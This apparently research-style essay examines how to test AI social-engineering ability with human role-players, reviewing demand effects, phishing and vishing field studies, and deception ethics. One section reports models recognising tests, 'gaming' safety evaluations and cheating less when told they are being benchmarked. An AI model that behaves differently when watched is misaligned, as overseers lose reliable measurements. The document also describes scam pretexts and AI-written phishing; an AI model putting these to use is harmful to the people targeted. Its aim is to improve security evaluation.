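Mummolo and Peterson found much less of an effect than Orne's account would suggest. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people, and told some of them the hypothesis beforehand. In one experiment, people chose between news stories from different outlets, and the hypothesis was that they would prefer an outlet friendly to their party. Explicit statements of the hypothesis generally raised the share of people who could identify it, but the information did not make the results any more favourable to the hypothesis.

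The researchers then offered some people 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the offer increased one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5, though the second increase was only borderline statistically significant. The offer made no detectable difference in the samples from a commercial survey company. Many respondents could not identify the hypothesis even after reading it. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a blog post, discusses the researcher Sood's argument that inattention explains the whole result.

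Other evidence is also fairly reassuring. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) used the strong "favour" wording to try to overturn four standard results in economics. This failed with students, and with online workers it only produced a false effect where none should exist. Students who were asked to choose higher values offered an average of $6.11 for a lottery ticket with a 90% chance of winning $10. The average across all groups was $6.33, so the request had no visible effect. Most of the tasks involved valuing lotteries or choosing when to receive money, and students may feel less pressure to oblige in such tasks than when somebody asks them for something. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a review, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

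*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately told participants what to expect. On average, behaviour moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, but the plausible range for any single new study runs from 0.46 away from the hypothesis to 0.89 towards it. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a particular test will be near the average.

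The survey evidence transfers poorly to live conversation with trained players. Mummolo and Peterson studied questionnaires that people fill in alone, and they note that theorists consider such automated studies the least likely to show these effects, because no researcher is present to give hints. Their respondents were often inattentive, while trained players have to pay attention. Most importantly, Mummolo and Peterson measured differences between two versions of an experiment. Respondents would have had to work out which version they had and what the researchers expected from it to inflate such a difference, whereas a player who wants to raise a compliance rate only has to say yes.

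A live call may weaken the pressure in one respect, because a player busy answering an insistent caller has less time to wonder what the evaluator wants. Nobody seems to have measured how these effects balance in conversations with an AI, and de Quidt and colleagues left even the comparison between online and laboratory studies to future research. The survey results are a reasonable guide to whether a difference between two models is real when the players are volunteers who read a brief at home and take a few calls from blinded attackers. They are a much weaker guide to the compliance rate itself, especially when the players work for the evaluator.

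## What the player knows about the test

Players can only try to give the evaluator the expected result if they know something about the test. Such knowledge also changes the behaviour of players who aren't trying to please the evaluator, because people who expect fraud look for it. A player may know four things, each of which affects the compliance rate differently.

| What the player knows | How the player finds out | Possible effect |
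| --- | --- | --- |
| This is a study | The consent form, the pay, the fictional company | The player has nothing real to lose, so may give secrets away more freely or just play along |
| The study concerns security | The advertisement, the training, warnings in the brief | The player looks for signs of fraud |
| This caller is hostile | A familiar pretext, or a test in which only attackers call | The player refuses, whatever the caller says |
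| The caller is an AI | An odd phrase, a delay, a hint in the consent form | The player becomes suspicious, or assumes it is an ordinary automated service |

Role-players always know that they are in a study, because they agreed to play a part. Evaluators can hide the security purpose from volunteers who read a short brief, but they can hardly hide it from players who have spent an hour learning identity checks. The warnings in the Lisbon vishing experiment show that even a few sentences about security can make a large difference.

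A player who knows that a particular caller is hostile has no reason to consider the caller's story, so the test no longer measures whether the AI can deceive anyone. Players can work out who is hostile if every attacker in the test is an AI and every honest caller is a person, because they only need to recognise that a caller is an AI. Evaluators can remove this clue by having an AI make some of the honest calls.

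### Better at spotting fraud, or just more suspicious?

In *The design of phishing studies* (2015), Parsons, McCormac and colleagues asked 117 people to play a fictional person and decide what to do with 50 emails, half of them phishing. Everyone knew that the study was about managing email, but the researchers told only half the participants that it was about phishing. The informed half were significantly better at telling phishing from genuine email.

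Parsons and colleagues first described the experiment in a 2013 paper. Citing that paper, Lillie (2017) reports in *Think before you click* that informed participants also took significantly longer, but were no more inclined to call emails phishing in general. Parsons and colleagues suggested that these participants decided more diligently. By contrast, Lillie reports that participants in a 2007 study by Anandpara and colleagues, who knew they were taking a phishing test, seemed more inclined to judge any email to be phishing.

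Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell two kinds of thing apart, separates these two effects. In a help-desk test, a hit is a refusal to help an attacker, and a false alarm is a refusal to help a genuine caller. The measure of how well a player tells them apart is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84.

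In the model behind the formula, every caller arouses some suspicion in the player, and attackers arouse more on average than genuine callers do. The player refuses any caller who arouses more suspicion than a certain threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. A player who learns to spot attackers increases d′, while one who merely becomes more cautious lowers only the threshold.

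The table uses invented figures for three groups of players.

| Players | Attackers refused | Genuine callers refused | d′ | Compliance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not told about security | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 40% |
| Told, and better at telling callers apart | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 20% |
| Told, and merely more suspicious | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | 20% |

Players in both informed groups complied half as often as the uninformed players. An evaluator who sends only attackers would see no difference between the two informed groups. Lillie points out that covert tests on employees have the same weakness, because researchers who send fake phishing emails don't see how employees treat the genuine emails they receive.

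The distinction matters because an evaluator can roughly correct for suspicion. Suppose a real help desk refuses only 5% of genuine callers, and its staff distinguish attackers from genuine callers as well as the uninformed players did, with a d′ of 1.09. Since z(5%) is about −1.64, z for the staff's hit rate is 1.09 − 1.64 = −0.55, so they would refuse 29% of attackers and the AI would succeed 71% of the time. The merely suspicious players give the same estimate because their d′ is the same, even though the AI succeeded against only 20% of them.

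For players who became better at telling callers apart, the same calculation gives a success rate of only 48%. This is too low because the warning gave these players an ability that the staff lack, and no adjustment for suspicion can correct for that. Parsons and colleagues found this kind of change, so evaluators can't assume that a warning only makes players more cautious. The correction also depends on suspicion following a normal curve with the same spread for attackers and genuine callers, which may not be true of real conversations.

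The priming effect (the change from alerting people to phishing) may be smaller in a live conversation. People sorting emails can slow down and inspect each one, but a help-desk player with an impatient caller has less time to do so. Unlike an email, an AI can also respond to a player's doubts. Evaluators could check whether warned players take longer to reply. If they do, the warning has probably changed how carefully they consider each request.

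Players who know about the test can still be deceived. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, cite an experiment in which people who were looking for phishing failed to detect 47% of it. They also report that in the experiment by Parsons and colleagues, more educated people were less susceptible when they knew about the phishing. A warning may therefore help some players more than others and change which players appear vulnerable.

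Refusals need careful scoring because players can refuse for reasons other than suspicion. Researchers who hide a study's purpose can't ask participants "Is this phishing?", so they have to infer suspicion from choices such as deleting the email. But someone may delete a genuine email because it looks irrelevant. To prevent this, Lillie tells participants that every email is relevant to the person they are playing. A help-desk brief that states what the player is authorized to do serves the same purpose.

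Players may also want to check before deciding. Kleitman and colleagues asked 150 students to handle 40 emails and let them keep each one, bin it or seek more information. The researchers counted seeking more information about a genuine email as correct. Similarly, a help-desk player who asks a genuine caller for a staff number has done nothing wrong. The evaluator should record a false alarm only if the player turns away someone who was entitled to help.

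### How often attackers call

Honest callers stop players from expecting an attack only if they greatly outnumber the attackers. Half the emails in the experiment by Parsons and colleagues were phishing, and a third of the calls in the Lisbon experiment were malicious. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, which also used equal numbers of phishing and genuine emails, acknowledges that most people receive far fewer phishing emails than genuine ones. It connects the problem with truth-default theory, which holds that people presume others are honest until something makes them doubt it. A player who has just dealt with two fraudsters no longer presumes that the next caller is honest.

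In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) varied the frequency of attacks. Participants did a simulated clerical job that involved 300 emails, some containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 per person). An individual attack was significantly more likely to succeed when attacks made up 1% of the emails. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, in which people are worse at detecting something when it is rare.

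Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so a cut from 5% to 1% would lower accuracy more than a cut from 20% to 5%, because the first is a fivefold reduction and the second is fourfold. Reducing attacks from every second call to every fifth is therefore not enough to bring players' behaviour most of the way to realistic.

Realistic attack frequencies make tests much longer, however. If one caller in a hundred is an attacker and each call lasts ten minutes, a player takes 16.5 hours of honest calls for every attack. A test with 30 attacks would need 495 hours of honest calls, compared with 20 hours if one call in five were an attack.

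Evaluators can save time by keeping the honest requests short. At two minutes each, 99 of them take about three hours and 20 minutes, so a player could handle them all in one shift and receive a single attack at an unpredictable moment. Handling so many short requests also reproduces some of the monotony of a real help desk. If a player has to face several attacks, the evaluator should report the first separately, because each attack can put the player on guard against later ones.

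Telling players that attacks are rare isn't enough. If the brief says one caller in a hundred is dishonest but players meet an attacker every half hour, they will soon trust their own experience over the brief.

### A week of chat with a hidden AI

The romance-scam experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, which WIRED covered, hid more from its participants than any role-played test could. The volunteers knew they were in a study, but Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues told them it was about how people form relationships online and that each of them would exchange messages with two people for a week. One of the two was an AI, and both were following a plan based on scammers' playbooks and conversations with real victims.

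Participants chatted with each partner on WhatsApp, by text alone, for at least 15 minutes a day. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade them to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform a scammer would recommend. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human partners persuaded 18%. Participants also rated the AI significantly higher for trust, especially emotional trust.

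Only 22 people finished the experiment, so those percentages represent about ten and four people. The 95% Wilson intervals are roughly 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the humans. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but that depends on how many people complied with both partners. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, six people complied only with the AI and none only with the human. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both apps, the split was ten to four, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

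The two partners also recommended different apps, each with its own pretext. The human suggested a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some of the gap may exist because people found a productivity app more useful. The researchers could have avoided this by randomly assigning the apps to the partners.

Another ten people enrolled but withdrew before the end. The researchers say these people left because of the time commitment or a lack of interest. But real targets also escape scams by losing interest, so the people who left may have been harder to persuade. The AI's compliance rate among all 32 who enrolled would be about 31% if all ten would have refused, and about 63% if all ten would have complied. Since everyone had both an AI and a human partner, the dropouts can't have left the AI with a more gullible group than the humans had.

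The human partners worked at a university and had six hours of training. Real scammers often have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues therefore think the human partners probably performed worse than real scammers would. Participants typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which suggests it was much better at keeping a conversation going. However, participants were told to chat every day, so they couldn't ignore a partner as a real target can.

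Hiding the AI mostly worked. Some participants had doubts during the week, but nearly all of them decided that their partner was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight, since people who know that an AI was present can reinterpret mistakes they had excused. It is also easier to choose the likelier of two candidates than to notice an AI when nobody has mentioned one.

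An evaluator running a role-played test therefore can't find out whether players recognised an AI just by asking them at the end to identify it. Orne's advice to begin with an open question also applies here, and the evaluator should record whether players mention AI without prompting.

### The ethics of hiding the test

This experiment could measure participants' trust only because the researchers deceived them. *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, by Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, describes a conflict between making an experiment ethical, which means not exposing participants to risk, and making it accurate, which means having a success rate close to that of a real attack. Precautions taken for ethical reasons can change how participants see the experiment and so make it less accurate. *To Deceive or not to Deceive* describes a similar dilemma. People behave differently when they know someone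 is monitoring them, but researchers who monitor them secretly face accusations of breaking the law.

Ethics boards allow deception under certain conditions, and those in Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* are fairly typical. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, and it must be impracticable without leaving information out of the consent form. The omission must not harm participants' rights or welfare. Whenever possible, researchers must also give participants the missing information in a debriefing.

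Gressel and colleagues obtained approval under the minimal-risk rule. Volunteers agreed to have their chats recorded and understood that the researchers could not disclose everything in advance. The researchers screened them for severe distress at enrolment and kept the conversations platonic. Software searched the messages for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a staff member reviewed the chats twice a day. If a problem arose, staff could pause both chats, phone the participant or refer them to counselling. At the end, participants learned about the AI and could have their data deleted.

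The best argument for the deception is that volunteers who knew one partner was a fraudster couldn't have shown how much trust that fraudster would win from people who didn't know. The researchers also argued that the risks were no greater than those of everyday messaging, where people can't be sure who they are talking to. They recorded no cases of distress, and their results may help protect people from a crime that does enormous harm.

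The comparison with everyday messaging is weak, though, because most strangers online aren't following a scammer's playbook. People also grew attached to the AI, and one participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." No distress was recorded among the 32 people, but that doesn't establish that the method is safe, since a study of that size could easily miss a harm that affects one person in 20. Consent is also incomplete, because some people who would happily join a study of online friendship would refuse one in which an AI tries to win their trust under false pretences.

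Ethics codes require researchers to debrief deceived participants and let them withdraw their data, but *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* points out that participants who close the browser window partway through may get neither chance. Nearly a third of the volunteers left the romance-scam experiment early. An evaluator who hides an AI from volunteers should get permission at enrolment to contact them later, so that those who leave early also learn whether they were talking to an AI.

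Role-players can give much fuller consent, because they can agree in advance both to blinding and to callers who lie. Oregon State encourages researchers to consider a similar consent process when they plan to withhold information. With this consent, the evaluator can conceal facts about individual calls without lying about the test as a whole. This is enough to answer most questions about help desks and suppliers. Deceiving volunteers is much easier to justify when the question is about personal trust, which a role-player would have to imitate, and the AI asks for something as harmless as an app.

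Role-players still need a debriefing. The evaluator can reasonably wait until the last call of the test is over, because players who learn which callers were attackers may warn colleagues who haven't finished. But players who become upset should get an explanation at once, even if the evaluator loses some data. The evaluator should also tell players that giving in to the AI was not a failure and won't count against them when the evaluator hires again.

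### When the AI recognises the test

The AI may also work out that it is in a test, and a stilted player can reveal this. A help-desk player doesn't resemble an employee at the end of an evening shift if they repeat the brief word for word, never mistype and have no other callers waiting. Giving the same refusal in every conversation looks equally artificial.

Current models often recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2, which come from an audit that used tools for reading the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, these readings linked recognising a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32% to 36%. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in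 which direction.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario it was given was probably fictional.

A model's behaviour may depend more on what it thinks a test measures than on whether it recognises the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI-tested models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation measured changed their success rates substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite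 effects.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. Telling the model in one added sentence that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The Fable 5.2 result appears to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, but the two may be compatible because the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The author calls the work very tentative.

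In a social-engineering test, a model's wrong guess about the test could raise or lower the compliance rate. A model that thinks the evaluator is testing its honesty may refuse to lie, and so look less persuasive than it is. One that thinks everybody is acting may deceive the player more freely than it would deceive a real employee. It is hard to establish afterwards what a model believed. For example, it remains uncertain what the agents in the July 2026 incident believed about the people they targeted.

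If the evaluator only wants to know what the AI can do, the simplest solution is to tell it that the target is a consenting role-player and ask it to try its hardest. The model then doesn't have to guess whether it is being tested, so it learns nothing new from a player's stilted manner. But the model might exploit this by telling the player that they both know this is an exercise, so the password doesn't matter. Such appeals would not work on a real employee, so the evaluator would have to forbid them or score them separately.

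This solution doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know whether the AI would deceive people of its own accord. Players then have to be convincing, which they can do by putting the brief into their own words, leaving typing mistakes in, and handling other requests during the conversation so that their delays are real. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes making tests more realistic by starting from real conversations with the identifying details removed. This method can't replace a player, because a recorded employee can't react to a new lie. But real help-desk chats would be good models for the players' replies.

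Evaluators can measure how convincing the players are by showing the model a mixture of real and role-played help-desk chats and asking which come from tests. Its hits and false alarms give a d′, just as a player's do, and a value near zero means it can't tell them apart. But a model might recognise a test without saying so. To measure how much its beliefs affect the compliance rate, evaluators can randomly vary what they tell the model about the test's purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the model persuades 40% of players when told that the test concerns persuasion, but 15% when told that it concerns honesty, its belief about the purpose could affect compliance more than anything the players do.

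## How role-players compare with genuine targets

A role-player's decision is useful to an evaluator only if it indicates what a genuine target would do. A genuine target is a person acting in their own life or job, unaware of any test. Psychologists debated whether role-players' behavior matches that of genuine participants long before anyone tested AI systems, because role-play once seemed like a way to stop deceiving people in experiments.

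### Can acting replace deception?

In *Human Use of Human Subjects* (1967), the psychologist Herbert Kelman complained that his colleagues now routinely deceived participants. He thought this wronged the participants and would eventually ruin the method, since people who had heard about such experiments would stop believing what researchers told them. He wanted researchers to explore alternatives such as role-play, in which participants know that the situation is invented.

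In *Role Playing: Psychology by Consensus* (1969), Jonathan Freedman rejected role-playing as a substitute for real experiments. He argued that role-players can only show how people think they would behave. Their guesses may be right, but a researcher can only find out by running the real experiment, which makes the role-play unnecessary. People are also most likely to guess wrongly when the real behaviour is surprising, and experiments are in large part meant to find such behaviour.

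Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, from the early 1960s, seem to support Freedman. An experimenter told each participant to give a man in another room increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The man was working with Milgram, and the shocks were fake. In the best-known early version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts. But when Milgram described the procedure to psychiatrists, students and other adults, they expected that they themselves would stop long before that. The psychiatrists thought only about one person in a thousand would reach the end, so an evaluator relying on their estimate would have been wrong by a factor of several hundred.

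Don Mixon replied in *Instead of Deception* (1972) that predicting behaviour from a summary is different from acting in a scene. Readers of a summary already know the experiment is about cruelty, while someone acting it out faces an experimenter who hears the screams, stays calm and says the experiment must go on. Mixon had people act out Milgram's procedure and rewrote the scene until he had versions in which every player obeyed and others in which every player refused. Players obeyed when the experimenter's calm suggested that nothing was really wrong, and refused when the scene made clear that the usual safeguards had failed.

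Other researchers, including O'Leary, Willis and Tomich in 1970 and Geller in 1978, also staged the procedure with people who knew the shocks were fake. Many of these role-players obeyed to the end, in proportions not far from Milgram's, so role-playing reproduced the result that people had failed to predict.

The role-players and Milgram's participants may have obeyed at similar rates for different reasons. Many of Milgram's participants visibly suffered as they obeyed, while a role-player who knows that nobody is being hurt has little reason to stop. Orne and Holland had already argued in 1968 that many of Milgram's participants probably suspected that the shocks were harmless. If so, those participants were partly role-playing too, and the similarity in rates is less impressive.

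A player on a live call with an AI spends most of the conversation responding to what the caller actually says, as the participants in Mixon's scenes did. This is an advantage over asking people how they would treat a suspicious caller. When deciding what to do, though, the player may start predicting whether the employee they are playing would reset the password. As with Mixon's rewritten scenes, disclosure in the Lisbon vishing experiment depended heavily on the brief. Freedman's central point also still holds, because nobody can tell how well role-players imitate genuine targets without observing genuine targets.

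### The online banking experiment

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007). They asked 67 customers of a single bank to do banking tasks on its website. Of these, 28 used their own accounts. Another 19 played a doctor catching up on his banking, with a login that the researchers supplied. The remaining 20 played the same doctor, but their instructions added that he wanted to keep his password secure.

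Each participant sat alone in a Harvard classroom with a laptop. Software on the laptop made three logins in a row look less and less safe, though the real connection stayed secure. At the first login, it removed the signs of an encrypted connection, such as the lock icon. At the second, it also replaced the customer's security image with a notice about an upgrade. (The customer chooses this image in advance, and the bank says not to type a password unless it appears.) At the third, it showed a full-page browser warning that someone might be trying to intercept the customer's data. The table shows how many people entered the password anyway.

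| Sign of a forged site | Played a role | Played a security-conscious role | Used their own account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sign of encryption | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
| Security image missing | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Full-page warning | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

The groups shrink from row to row because the researchers dropped anyone whose behaviour they could not confirm. They scored people by how many signs they ignored and compared the groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one group tends to rank above another. The people using their own accounts behaved more securely than the two role-playing groups combined (P = 0.037; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time) and more securely than the security-conscious role-players alone (P = 0.038).

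The most important comparison here is between the own-account group and the plain role-players, because they differed only in whether they played a role. Their results were not significantly different (P = 0.184), which is not surprising with about 20 people in each group. Detecting a true gap between 56% and 36% four times out of five would have required roughly 100 people per group.

The pooled result is also fragile. On the last task, three people using their own accounts reported entering their passwords, but the software had recorded nothing, so the researchers excluded them. If all three remembered correctly, 11 of 25 people using their own accounts (44%) ignored the warning, compared with 22 of 35 role-players (63%), and chance could easily explain a gap of that size. If none of the three entered their passwords, the figure for own accounts drops to 32% and the gap grows. Even without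 this problem, a 95% interval for the difference runs from almost nothing to about 48 percentage points. The experiment gives some reason to think that playing a role makes people less careful, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The explanation is at least plausible. Schechter and colleagues cite work by Whalen and Inkpen, whose participants shopped online with invented credit card details. Many didn't check whether a page was secure, because it "was not their own data".

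Players given the security-conscious role were, if anything, less careful than the others, although chance could explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the hint was too subtle, or that an extra paragraph about the doctor drew people further into the role. In Lisbon, by contrast, the strongest briefs named the secrets that players should protect.

In the second row of the table, nearly everyone whose own bank account seemed to be at risk still typed in the password when the security image was gone. Having something to lose didn't help people who noticed nothing wrong or accepted the excuse about an upgrade. The large gap between role-players and the rest appeared only when the sign was impossible to miss. If the same holds in conversation, players and genuine targets may respond alike to an AI whose story raises no doubts, and differ mainly once they become suspicious and have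 to decide whether to act on it. This is a guess from one small experiment with web pages, but evaluators could check it by comparing calls in which players voiced a doubt with calls in which they didn't.

None of the 67 was a genuine target, however, because they had all signed a consent form and knew that researchers were observing them in some way. The experiment compared role-assigned participants with deceived volunteers, but did not compare either group with customers at home.

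### Patrick's criticism and the replies

In *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* (2007), the usability researcher Andrew Patrick praised the research but objected to several parts of the method. He thought that even the figures for participants who used their own accounts overstated how often real customers would ignore the signs.

The researchers excluded 21 people from the experiment. Three of them refused to sign the consent form because they were worried about their banking data. Another five said they could not remember their passwords or the answers to their security questions, and Patrick suspected that some were making an excuse. The experiment may therefore have lost up to eight of its most cautious people.

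The task itself was another source of pressure. The flyers offered $25 to people who would "help make online banking better", and participants had to finish each errand before they received the next. Refusing to log in meant failing the task and, as they saw it, letting the researchers down. Patrick also cited Milgram to argue that students in a university building will do a lot because someone in authority seems to expect it, and that they will take a series of growing risks more readily than one large one. The risk rose with each of the three logins, as the shocks did in Milgram's experiment.

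Patrick proposed hiding the login inside another task. Participants would prepare an investment plan, which would require looking up their current savings. Those who didn't want to visit the bank's website could skip that step, and the researchers would still count them. Participants would come from the general public, and each would face only one suspicious login.

The replies appeared as comments under Patrick's article. Schiffman, a colleague of Dhamija who had reviewed the paper, pointed out that people who dislike being watched don't necessarily check for lock icons. Only three participants had mentioned privacy, and raising that number to eight required assuming that others had lied about forgetting their passwords, though Schiffman considered forgetting a password entirely ordinary. Patrick had also complained that the researchers never checked whether participants understood the risk.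 Schiffman answered that the experiment's finding was that users did not understand it.

Another reader raised a problem that Patrick had missed. The participants had apparently typed in the bank's address themselves, so they had more reason to trust the page than someone who follows a link in an email. Schechter and colleagues had already acknowledged that the study setting could have made participants either less or more cautious. Participants may have felt safe on a university campus, but they may also have been on their guard because they knew they were being observed. At home they would have had stronger reasons to log in, such as a bill due.

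Most of Patrick's points concern how often people ignore warnings overall. The campus, the flyer, the fee and the escalating signs were the same for all three groups, so they can't easily explain why role-players did worse. The objection about forgotten passwords may even mean that the published results understate the gap between role-players and people using their own accounts. Role-players had their passwords on a sheet of paper, so forgetting should have removed people only from the own-account group. If some of the five people removed were secretly being careful, that group was more cautious than the published results show.

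The criticism also applies to the baseline that evaluators of AI systems might use to judge role-players. Volunteers who act as themselves are still in a study, with a task to finish and a researcher to please. If evaluators measure role-players against these volunteers, both groups could differ from genuine targets in the same direction, and the comparison would not reveal it.

### What genuine targets do

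To avoid this, researchers have to approach people who don't know they are taking part in a study. Universities have done much of this work, usually on their own staff.

The nearest field equivalent to a vishing test is an experiment from the University of Twente in the Netherlands, which Bullée, Montoya and colleagues published in 2016 as *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*. Four students phoned 48 researchers at their desks on an ordinary Monday. The caller said that the target's computer was sending out spam, offered to fix it within two or three minutes, and asked the target to download and run a program from an unfamiliar website. To reassure the target, the caller said that there was nothing to be ashamed of and mentioned having already helped three people that morning.

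Of the 26 employees who remembered no warning, 12 (46%) ran the program. Others remembered receiving a leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with a reminder. Of these, 1 of the 11 who had received the materials a week earlier ran the program, compared with 6 of the 11 who had received them two weeks earlier. The researchers counted anyone who couldn't recall the materials as unwarned, so the comparison may overstate the materials' effect if forgetful people are also easier to deceive. The University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) reports the result as 40%, which is the rate for warned and unwarned employees together.

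Compliance was even higher face to face. *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée et al., 2015) reports that 62.5% of unwarned employees and 37% of warned employees handed over their keys when a stranger asked for them.

A much larger telephone experiment found much lower success rates. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) reports on automated calls to 3,000 work numbers at Arizona State University. A recorded or synthetic voice claimed to come from the tax authority or a payroll office and asked people to key in the last four digits of their social security number. Just under 5% overall entered something. Excluding those who later said the call had not convinced them, between 0.3% and 10.3% had possibly fallen for it, depending on the version. The payroll story worked far better than the tax story, and the most successful version also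 displayed a plausible office name on the phone.

Genuine targets can also disrupt an experiment while it is running. The university's journalism school emailed a warning to its staff less than five hours after the first calls. The telephone office blocked some of the calls, and after complaints the ethics board suspended the experiment for about 12 hours. Role-players can't warn one another unless the evaluator lets them.

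Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz emailed users of an online auction site the kind of questions that buyers send to sellers. Each email contained a link that looked suspicious but led to the genuine site, so the researchers never handled a password. They knew that someone had logged in when they received a reply. One kind of suspicious link drew replies from 11% of recipients (±3 percentage points) within a day, and another drew replies from 7%.

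In *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019) tested 10,929 employees of a Dutch ministry. Among those who had received no training, about a third clicked the link in a fake email, and 22% went on to give their password. Three earlier emails about phishing lowered the share who gave their password by about 6 percentage points, and one earlier practice attack lowered it by 8.

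Distler (2023), in *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, studied a small sample in detail. Fourteen university employees let a webcam film them at work for an hour, believing the study was about how people use technology. After 55 minutes they received a message that seemed to come from a professor they worked for or with, asking them to try logging in to a new website. Four of the 14 clicked the link. Distler warns against reading this as a general click rate, and with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 55%.

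Of the four people who clicked, one was waiting for an email about a new website, and three described their reaction as automatic. Those who didn't click had often noticed that the professor's email was in the wrong language or used their full name instead of a nickname. A role-player has no history with an invented professor that would help them notice such mistakes, and is unlikely to do anything automatically for a fictional employer.

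Researchers have begun to use AI in these field experiments, mostly to write the messages. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, emailed about 7,700 people at a university. A language model searched the web for each address, built a profile of the person and wrote a tailored message, for about three cents an email. Of the people who received these messages, 10.0% clicked, compared with 3.9% for generic messages and 24.2% for messages that people had personalised by hand.

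Human-written scams don't always work better than AI-written ones. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reports that people fell for the AI-written scams more often. Which kind works better presumably depends on the model and on how much effort the human writers put in.

No published field experiment appears to have had an AI hold a live telephone conversation with employees who didn't know they were being tested. The automated calls in Arizona could not answer questions, and the callers at Twente were people. Criminals often succeed without AI. *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how a hacker phoned a customer support agent at the Dutch telecoms company Odido, captured the agent's login with a fake web page, and stole the details of more than six million people. The agent was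 a genuine target, but we can't tell from one success how many other agents hung up.

### Why these rates don't line up with role-play rates

The 46% at Twente is close to the 52% of role-players who disclosed a secret in Lisbon. This similarity is not evidence that role-play works, because an evaluator who chose a different field experiment could have concluded that role-players are ten times too gullible. The experiments differ in what people knew, what counted as success and whom the researchers counted.

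| Experiment | What the targets knew | What counted as success | Out of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullée and colleagues | Nothing about the test, though some had received a leaflet on scams | Running the caller's program | Employees who answered the phone |
| Tu and colleagues | Nothing until a recording at the end of the call | Entering digits without later calling the scam unconvincing | All numbers dialled, including those that went to voicemail |
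| Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz | Nothing | Logging in through a suspicious link | All messages sent |
| Baillon and colleagues | Nothing until afterwards, though a notice had reminded everyone about passwords | Clicking, or giving a password | All employees emailed |
| Distler | That a researcher was watching, but not that the study concerned phishing | Clicking | Everyone observed |
| Czybik and colleagues | The emails were part of the university's phishing-awareness training | Clicking | Everyone emailed |

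Differences in engagement probably distort the comparison most. In a role-played test, every player takes the call and listens, whereas most people in the field never engage. Most of the calls in Arizona reached an answering machine, and only 256 of the 3,000 people called pressed 1 to hear more. Of those 256, 148 entered digits, which is 5% of everyone called and 58% of those who pressed 1. Neither figure is the right one to compare with a role-play rate, because the 5% counts people who never heard the story and the 58% leaves out everyone who listened and hung up, as a sceptical player might have done.

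In the auction-site experiment, 15% of recipients replied when the link looked normal, so most people ignored even a harmless-looking message or never saw it. The suspicious version got replies from 11%. If those people would also have answered the normal version, they make up nearly three-quarters of the people the researchers could reach. The margins of error are wide, but an attack with an 11% yield was evidently very effective on people who paid attention to it.

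Success rates also depend on what researchers count as success. At the ministry, the same email had a success rate of about 33% when they counted clicks and about 22% when they counted passwords. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) covers an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks and recommends that organisations measure leaked credentials and reports to the security team, not only clicks. A password reset by a help desk is further along in an attack than a click or a leaked password, since the worker has to do something for the attacker after a conversation.

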